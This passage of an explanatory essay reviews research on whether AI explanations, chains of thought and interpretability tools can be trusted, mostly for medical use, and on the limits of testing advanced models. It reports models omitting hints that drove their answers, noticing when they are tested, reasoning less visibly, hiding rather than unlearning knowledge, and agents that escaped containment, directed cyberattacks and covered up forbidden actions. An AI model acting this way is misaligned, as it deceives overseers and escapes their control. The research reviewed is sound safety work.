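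The test left little room for improvement. The doctors were right 97.5% of the time when the system was more reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable. They had up to 90 seconds with each patient's records before seeing the AI's output, and had only three diagnoses to choose from. Chu and colleagues also gave every group explanations, so their study can compare formats but can't show whether any format was better than no explanation.

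Other studies tested the advice as a whole rather than the explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an assistant that makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient, and reports a sign of over-reliance. It also cites an earlier experiment in which access to GPT-4, now an old model, didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement. Evidently, good reasons from a capable model don't help physicians much if they don't know when to accept them.

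*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial in real care, was more reassuring about copying. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, so the physicians were probably not adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested how clinicians respond to AI errors by planting them in a simulation. Researchers working with real patients have to wait for the AI to make its own mistakes and record whether anyone catches them.

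## Readable intermediate steps in language models

A language model can write out its reasoning before it gives a diagnosis. This text, called a *chain of thought*, resembles the scores in a concept model because it comes between the patient's data and the answer, and people can read it. For example, a model might write that a breathless patient had surgery last week and has a swollen calf, and conclude that a blood clot has reached the lungs. A doctor can check both facts, but the model may have given that diagnosis because the referral letter suggested it, and might have given the same answer without the surgery or the swelling.

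### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes all the text so far, including its own output, through a fixed stack of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only up through the layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and then processes it as text. A calculation with too many successive steps for one pass therefore has to go through the written words.

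Suppose a model has to calculate a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and creatinine. It might write that the patient's creatinine clearance is 38 mL/min, then use that number to choose a dose. Changing the 38 to 83 would probably change the dose. But if a user asks which vitamin prevents scurvy, the same model can answer "vitamin C" without writing any intermediate steps. If the user requests step-by-step reasoning, it will still write some sensible sentences about collagen, but the answer doesn't depend on them.

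Developers train *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought before answering, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. This favours text that helps the model answer correctly, but it doesn't require the text to mention everything that affected the answer.

### Two early tests

Researchers have no complete, readable record of a model's calculation to compare with its written reasoning, so they change something and see how the answer changes. In a hint test, they ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a full account of the reasoning would mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They put misleading patterns and suggestions in prompts, and the models' answers shifted to match, while the written reasoning gave other reasons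 for those answers.

The other approach is to alter the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the text.

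How much the model's answer depended on its written reasoning varied widely between subjects. On algebra problems, writing out the steps raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, and the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On easy school science questions, the model was 96% accurate with or without the steps, and the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. But the gain in accuracy didn't fully predict how much the answer depended on the steps. On a set of logic questions, the steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answer depended on them more than in any other subject except algebra.

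Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models usually relied on their written reasoning less than smaller ones did, presumably because they could answer more questions without it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that later studies disagree about the effect of size, partly because they use different tests and models, but that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other language models.

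### Hint tests on reasoning models

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on two reasoning models, both now old, and published the results as *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length doesn't indicate that reasoning is complete.

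Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose developers have released them for anyone to run, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then had a language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and compared this with a method that searched for keywords first and used a panel of three models for unclear cases. These are the rates for some of the models:

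| Model | Chen and colleagues | Young, single judge | Young, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 75% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | | 85% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | | 68% | 99% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | | 40% | 37% |

The rates for DeepSeek-R1 range from 39% to 95%, so a single rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. Young used more explicit hints than Chen and colleagues, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. Young also ran each question only once with each hint, so some models may have switched answers by chance, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

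Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. The single judge found the hint acknowledged in the reasoning 79% of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, 54% when it was a professor's opinion, and 36% when it was a claim that the model had given this answer before. In a hospital, the closest equivalents to the last two are a consultant's opinion and a diagnosis already in the notes. If medical models behave similarly, a doctor who wants an independent second opinion might get the first opinion back with new reasons. Reliance on correct hints may be even harder to detect. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

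A doctor who reads only the explanation in the final answer may be reading a less informative text than the chain of thought. A rough keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Some companies don't show users the full chain of thought, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models reveal only summaries of it.

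*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, which a critic might call artificial. One of its methods was to ask a model opposite versions of a yes-or-no question. A medical equivalent would be to ask whether drug A is safer than drug B, and then whether B is safer than A. If the model answers yes both times and supports each answer with a different argument, at least one argument was made to fit the answer.

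### Do the stated reasons move the diagnosis?

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

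This is weaker evidence against the explanations than it sounds. If a patient with appendicitis has pain in the lower right abdomen, a fever and a high white cell count, hiding the fever wouldn't change a good doctor's diagnosis, even though the fever was one of the reasons for it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same criticism, that removing one step can't distinguish an unnecessary reason from one that the others back up. A better test would also remove several reasons together, as Afolabi and colleagues recommend for future work.

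They also report that removing reasons improved predictions more often than it harmed them, and take this as likely evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. But they calculated how often predictions improved using only the questions the model had first got wrong, of which ChatGPT had eight, and how often they worsened using only those it had got right. Across all questions, each model's accuracy fell by one to five percentage points.

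Their hint test, in which the researchers added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct, is more worrying. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it just as readily. However, a subtler trick of the kind Turpin and colleagues used no longer worked. When the correct answer to every example question was option B, the models hardly ever wrongly chose B on the next question.

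Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the facts of medical exam questions instead. (This team is different from the two led by a Xu in earlier sections.) They replaced "mild" with "severe", changed a finding from present to absent, or changed the patient's age or sex. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about mountain sickness, one model still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same 72.9% of the time.

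Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. The complaint is that the reasoning ignored the new facts, but a good explanation may leave out a patient's age if it makes no difference, so the 72.9% probably includes many harmless omissions. The mountain sickness example is worse, because the text described a question that nobody had asked.

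Damaging the written reasoning hardly changed the models' accuracy, and asking nine of them to reason step by step made them no more accurate than asking for the answer directly. The question remained visible, so a model could ignore the damaged text or repair it. The simplest explanation is that the models could answer these exam questions without the steps, as in the scurvy example. Most of the models were small or old and all the questions were multiple choice, so a stronger model working through a complicated case might depend much more on what it writes.

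Xu and colleagues call reasoning *decorative* if it doesn't cause the answer. It is unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did cause the answer, and their tests don't establish that it does. Like a heat map that happens to highlight a real nodule, decorative reasoning can support a decision about one patient without helping the doctor predict the model's next answer. *A rubric landscape* points out that reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so the doctor can't tell whether reasoning is decorative by checking that it is medically sound.

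### Useful without being complete

Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete and still consider them a valuable way to oversee AI. They argue mainly that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing down the steps. At least part of the reasoning for these tasks has to be in the text, and people can usually understand it because models learn to write from human language. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but they don't need to. Even on hard tasks, the text may omit some relevant reasoning.

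This explains part of the disappointing results from hint tests. A hint that option B is correct gives the model an answer without any intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes supporting results from a test called MonitorBench, in which readers of the reasoning did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps. Reading the reasoning should therefore be more useful when the model works through a difficult drug interaction than when a referral letter suggests a diagnosis, although doctors also need protection from misleading referral letters.

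*Monitorability* is how well a reader can use what they see to predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from faithfulness. A model doing a long multiplication may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. The text is incomplete, but anyone who knows the fact can still follow the calculation. Similarly, a chain of thought about a heart attack needn't state that the heart pumps blood.

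*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, used language models as the readers and scored them by multiplying their sensitivity by their specificity. Guessing gives 0.25 and a perfect reader gets 1. On this measure, the seizure score would get 0.78 in the Taiwanese study. The tests included two sets of health questions, one involving missing evidence and one involving a patient's opinion. Across all the tests, readers that saw only the chain of thought did much better than readers that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Most of the models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and scores were very low on one test of whether models change their answers to please the user.

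OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that a developer can run a smaller model with more written reasoning instead of a large one with little. The smaller model can be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it costs more to run, and the extra cost is called a "monitorability tax". A hospital could weigh this cost much as it would weigh the accuracy lost by using a readable score. Readers also did better when they could ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, especially if they could read the reasoning behind its reply.

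Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). Leading models scored well on difficult tasks. This is encouraging for doctors who want to check a model's argument, but reasoning that played no part in producing the answer could score just as well, because the rater doesn't test whether the model used it.

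The argument from difficulty also gets weaker as models improve, since a task that once required written steps may no longer do so. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes improve models' ability to reason without writing, and predicts that monitoring will become harder as models grow. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in pre-release tests. Training that rewards or penalises the readable text can also make it less informative, although *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026)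 proposes training models to be easier to monitor. A hospital therefore can't assume that a good result from 2025 applies to the model it buys now.

### The comparison with leakage

A chain of thought and a concept score can both mislead a reader who takes them for the whole basis of an answer, but they usually do so in different ways:

| | Concept model | Language model with a chain of thought |
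|---|---|---|
| What the answer can draw on | The concept scores only | The written steps and the original question |
| Usual fault | A score carries information that its name doesn't cover | The text omits something that affected the answer |
| How to test for it | Shuffle the concept labels and retrain | Plant a hint, or cut and alter the text |
| Effect of correcting a step | Usually changes the diagnosis, sometimes for the worse | May change nothing |
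| How to check a step | Compare it with an expert's label | Check the stated fact, then test separately whether it mattered |

A language model that writes out intermediate steps most resembles a concept model with a side channel, meaning extra unnamed features that let information bypass the concepts. The designer of a concept model can switch those features off, but a language model's side channel is the question itself, which is always available to the model. A researcher who removes or damages the written steps therefore has to allow for the model working them out again from the question.

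A chain of thought could also leak in the stricter sense, if its wording carried information that a reader wouldn't notice. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by having another model reword the reasoning, which is a bit like rounding a concept score. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording probably wasn't carrying much hidden information. However, they tested a 2023 model, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

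One remedy is to close the side channel. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that turns an image into a written caption, then has a separately trained classifier predict the answer from the caption alone. The classifier could still learn a shortcut, for instance if captions of collapsed lungs mention a chest tube, but people could find the tube in the text. The drawback is that the classifier can't use any detail the caption leaves out.

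For calculations, the model can write a computer program instead of an explanation. Lyu and colleagues proposed this in 2023, according to Young and to Lanham and colleagues. An ordinary computer runs the program, so the answer comes from the written steps. This would suit the drug dose example. But why the model chose that program may still be hidden, and few diagnoses can be written as a program.

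### Language models built to be read

Some researchers try to make the network itself readable, for example by giving a language model a concept layer like the one in a concept bottleneck model for images. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds such layers to an existing model so that users can inspect and change the concepts it uses. As with images, a fixed list of concepts often reduces accuracy, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), and some designs add a side channel to recover it.

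A longer list of concepts leaves out less. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a model with more than 100,000 concepts, far more than earlier designs, and its developers hope to reach millions. Nobody could read them all for each patient. A doctor might look at the few that contributed most to a particular word, but, as with the 4,000-term additive model, the dangerous concept may not be among them. Under Merry and colleagues' proposed test for readability, the developer would also have to explain how all the concepts combine.

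Another approach is to remove most of the network's connections, which makes it easier to find the part responsible for any one behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, forced to zero. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of connections that could still perform a simple task. These sets, called *circuits*, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Disabling the units in a circuit severely impaired the model's performance on the task. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a surrogate can offer by matching the model's answers, because it tests the parts of the model that produce those answers.

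*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the weights that remain in these sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. A weight may still do different jobs in different circuits, so its explanation in one task may not cover its role in another. The paper also reports that these models retain only some ability to model language. They are useful for studying how a network does simple tasks, but a hospital that used one for diagnosis would lose a great deal of performance.

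Researchers may be able to study a capable model through a sparse one. The 2025 paper describes training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. The ordinary model could keep its performance while researchers read the sparse one. But the sparse model would be a post-hoc explanation in Rudin's sense, and researchers would have to test whether its circuits match what the ordinary model computes.

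## Whether testing alone could carry trust in advanced AI

Nobody can yet read a leading language model in full, and its written reasoning may leave out what mattered, so people who rely on one depend mostly on tests. London's argument for tested black boxes would cover these models if the tests were as good as a clinical trial. MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, had strengths that are hard to reproduce for general-purpose models, and especially for *agents*, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision:

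| What makes a trial persuasive | Breast screening software | General-purpose models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed product | One version | New versions every few months |
| A defined use | Scoring mammograms | Almost anything people ask for |
| A measurable outcome | Cancers found between screenings | No agreed measure for most tasks |
| Failures common enough to count | Between one and two per 1,000 women | The worst failures may be extremely rare |
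| Harm that people can stop | Researchers can halt the trial | An agent may act before anyone notices |
| A tool that doesn't react to testing | Scores a trial image like any other | May behave differently in a test |

Developers report their tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. By 11 June the company had changed the behavior of some safeguards and revised the card to match. By early December its researchers were writing about version 5.2. A trial that waited two years for its main outcome, as MASAI did, would have ended after several newer versions had replaced the one it tested.

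The range of uses makes testing just as difficult. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, with only high-level human direction, trained a scientific model that outperformed one recently published in *Science*. The card for version 5.1 covers cybersecurity tasks, including one based on Firefox. Success at either kind of task is weak evidence about how the model would manage a hospital's appointments.

Anthropic's automated assessment found that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping users misuse it, was low and similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. This is a bit like a non-inferiority trial, since it compares the new model with one already in use. But it measures behaviour in tests, and nobody can convert the result into a number of people harmed. Some independent evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic writes in the card for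 version 5.1 that METR's findings agreed with one of the company's own assessments.

That card also raises Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so even testing an agent may not be harmless. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), reported that groups of agents built by leading companies had escaped containment and disrupted the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge.

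Some models can also tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in their wording.

### A billion uses a day

By the rule of three, a clean record over n independent cases leaves an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. If people use a model a billion times a day, the limit on failures per day is

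1,000,000,000 × 3/n

| Test cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 53,000 (the size of MASAI's AI group) | 1 in 17,700 | 57,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If a person took ten minutes to check each result, checking three billion would take 500 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 250,000 people.

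These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a test can easily miss a fault that matters. If a fault occurs once in ten million uses, a test of a million cases has a 90% chance of missing it, and at a billion uses a day it would then occur about 100 times daily. That would hardly matter if the fault were a wrong date in a history essay, but it would matter if the fault deleted a patient's records.

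Testers can do better than this by searching for failures instead of sampling ordinary use. A fault that affects one conversation in ten million might appear in half of the conversations about some unusual topic, and a tester who thought of that topic would find the fault in minutes. Developers can also run many copies of a model at once, with no patients at risk. However, if the search finds nothing, the 3/n limit doesn't apply, because the cases don't represent ordinary use. The reassurance then depends on how well the testers guessed where to look, as with the network that recognised a collapsed lung by its chest tube.

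A model in such heavy use would also handle more than three billion cases in three days, so monitoring could in principle supply the missing numbers. But monitoring only works if somebody recognises the failures, and the companies whose agents escaped often didn't recognise them.

### A proof that nobody has to read

Sometimes people can check an output directly and don't need to trust the system that produced it. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November. It is 17 million lines long and would take a lifetime to read, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

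A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. They had established four things:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had gone over it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
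3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw file.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that another checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

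Mathematicians could be sure that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true before they had a complete account of the proof that a person could follow. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. Its 22 November version reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, which it leaves unproved.

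They still had to read the twenty or so lines that state the theorems. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that no machine can check whether those lines mean what mathematicians intend. Two of the statements, about functions related to the one in the original hypothesis, would be false if their strict inequalities allowed equality. People need to understand the lines and have good reason to trust the checkers, but they can ignore how Claude found the proof and how often Claude is wrong. Hanhart and Zohar's worry about applying an average to one patient doesn't arise, because the checkers examined this particular proof.

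A diagnosis has no such checker. Whether a patient has pneumonia depends on the state of her lungs, but the computer has only an image and some notes, which may be compatible with several diseases. A biopsy or the course of the illness may settle the diagnosis later, but the doctor often has to act first. Treatment can then hide the answer, as when a patient treated for a harmless tumour seems to have been saved by the treatment.

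Parts of a long agent task can be easy to check. A program can confirm that an agent's code passes its tests or that a dose follows from the patient's weight. But the user also cares about what the agent did along the way, such as whether it read private messages or switched off an alarm that was slowing it down. Mathematicians could state what they wanted in twenty lines, but nobody can write a complete list of everything an agent should leave alone. Even with such a list, checking whether the agent had complied would require a reliable record of everything it had affected.

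### What inspection could add

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for an "MRI for AI", a scan likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Amodei's main argument is that testing a deceptive model by its behaviour is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but isn't reliable. Amodei also thinks inspecting a model's internals could put bounds on the errors it might make, which would help with failures too rare for tests to find.

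Amodei bet that such a scan would be possible within five to ten years and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. At the time, Anthropic's researchers had found about 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model. They thought even a small model might contain a billion, so this was perhaps 3% of the total.

Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that inspecting a model's internals is not a realistic path to high reliability. He works on such inspection at Google DeepMind and used to hold the view he criticises. He accepts that a deceptive model could behave perfectly in tests, but thinks people hold testing to a stricter standard than inspection, whose tools also make errors. Proving that something is absent is especially hard. He asks how much of a model researchers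 would have to understand to be sure they hadn't missed a mechanism for deception, and whether even 99.99% would be enough. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate under the same conditions is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. There is no equivalent formula for an inspection that finds nothing.

Nanda still wants inspection as one of several imperfect safeguards, because it may fail in different cases from the others. Its value depends less on its overall accuracy than on whether it catches what tests miss. Suppose tests miss a deceptive model 20% of the time and inspection misses it 50% of the time. If the misses are independent, both methods fail 10% of the time. But if inspection misses every deceptive model that the tests miss, adding it doesn't help.

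The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda added a note saying that Amodei had not explicitly claimed inspection was the only reliable path. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since moved some way towards Nanda's more practical approach. Lindsey writes that its interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the text may catch fewer problems. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

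### Looking for a planted flaw

A blind audit can measure whether inspecting a model's internals helps people find its flaws. Amodei describes one in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some made good use of tools for looking inside the model.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many teams would have succeeded without the tools. The teams also knew there was something to find, which a company inspecting a new model wouldn't know. A stronger design, similar to Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with heat maps, would give the tools to a random half of the teams and include some models with no planted flaw, to count false alarms.

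False alarms are a concern. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotional situations, because their analysis hadn't corrected for the huge number of comparisons it made. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many methods for inspecting neural networks likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier found the same fault in some saliency maps. Anyone offering an MRI for AI should first show what results it gives on an untrained network.

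*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of what tests can miss. Developers sometimes retrain a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about cyberattacks, then check that it does worse on questions about the subject. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap examined appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the model's *neurons*, its individual computing units, helped to show how. Developers can't tell from the questions alone whether a model has lost the knowledge or still has it but doesn't use it.

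Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Neurons that people can read

A neuron outputs one number, which is large when the input contains what the neuron responds to. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of neurons in language models were an "incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts, and studied its features instead of the neurons.

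In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread much of the evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, a neuron in an early image network responded to both cats and cars, apparently because it detected a V shape common to both. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and cautions that the figures depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

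Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in a related model. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a passage about Colorado, for example, looks very different from most random passages. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its strong outputs with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

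Researchers at other organisations have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explaining a model's behaviour takes, roughly, no more neurons than learned features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still serve unrelated purposes at different times. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

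Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may be compatible, because a person can know what most of a model's parts respond to without knowing how they work together to produce an answer.

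The number of parts is a serious obstacle. Tigges and colleagues could discard all but about the strongest 8% of neuron outputs with little loss, but that still left 320 neurons per layer for every token. A network with 40 such layers would use 12,800 neurons for one token. inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

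The connections between a model's readable parts can also mislead. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a strong connection may join two parts that are never active together. A person tracing it would describe a mechanism the model doesn't use.

These findings make it harder to sort models into interpretable ones and black boxes. If Cammarata is right, a large language model is partly decomposable in Lipton's sense, because most of its parts have a plain meaning, but nobody could step through its calculation. It would pass the first level of Merry and colleagues' test, which requires a verifiable statement about each part, but fail the levels that require an explanation of how the parts combine. The descriptions are post-hoc explanations, but unlike a surrogate, they describe the parts that do the computing, and researchers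 can switch off a part to test its description.

Cammarata also reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of the early image network were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% were after some ordinary design changes that left the network's size and training data the same. Engineers had introduced these changes to help deep networks learn, so the network became easier to interpret without the deliberate restrictions in Rudin's definition of an interpretable model.

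### What carries over from medicine

London's case for testing applies to AI in one important respect, because theories of how large models work are at least as immature as many theories of disease. A convincing explanation of an artificial neuron could be as wrong as the theory behind radical mastectomy. London's requirement of a specific use can also be met more often than the table suggests. A hospital can limit a general-purpose model to one task and run a trial of that use, as the Kenyan clinics did, though it would have to decide how much to retest after each update.

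The case for relying on testing alone is weaker for agents with broad freedom to act. In MASAI, radiologists read every image, so the trial tested the software combined with expert review. An agent that works alone for hours has no expert checking its work. Average performance is also a sensible measure for breast screening, because one missed cancer doesn't cause others, but it would be a poor measure for an agent whose worst failure could outweigh the benefits of all its successes.

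The comparison with drugs also understates the value of inspection. Doctors prescribe lithium without knowing how it works, partly because brains are so hard to study, and that ignorance was a reason to rely on trials. A language model may be easier to understand, because researchers can record every number in a neural network, change any of them and run the same case again. Amodei also notes that collecting data is much easier for artificial networks than for biological ones.

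Doctors could see at once that the asthma rule looked wrong, but auditors of advanced AI will rarely have such a clear standard for judging what they find. A neuron that responds to the idea of being watched might help the model behave better during tests, or it might only help the model follow the plot of a spy novel. To find out which, auditors would have to switch the neuron off and test the model again.
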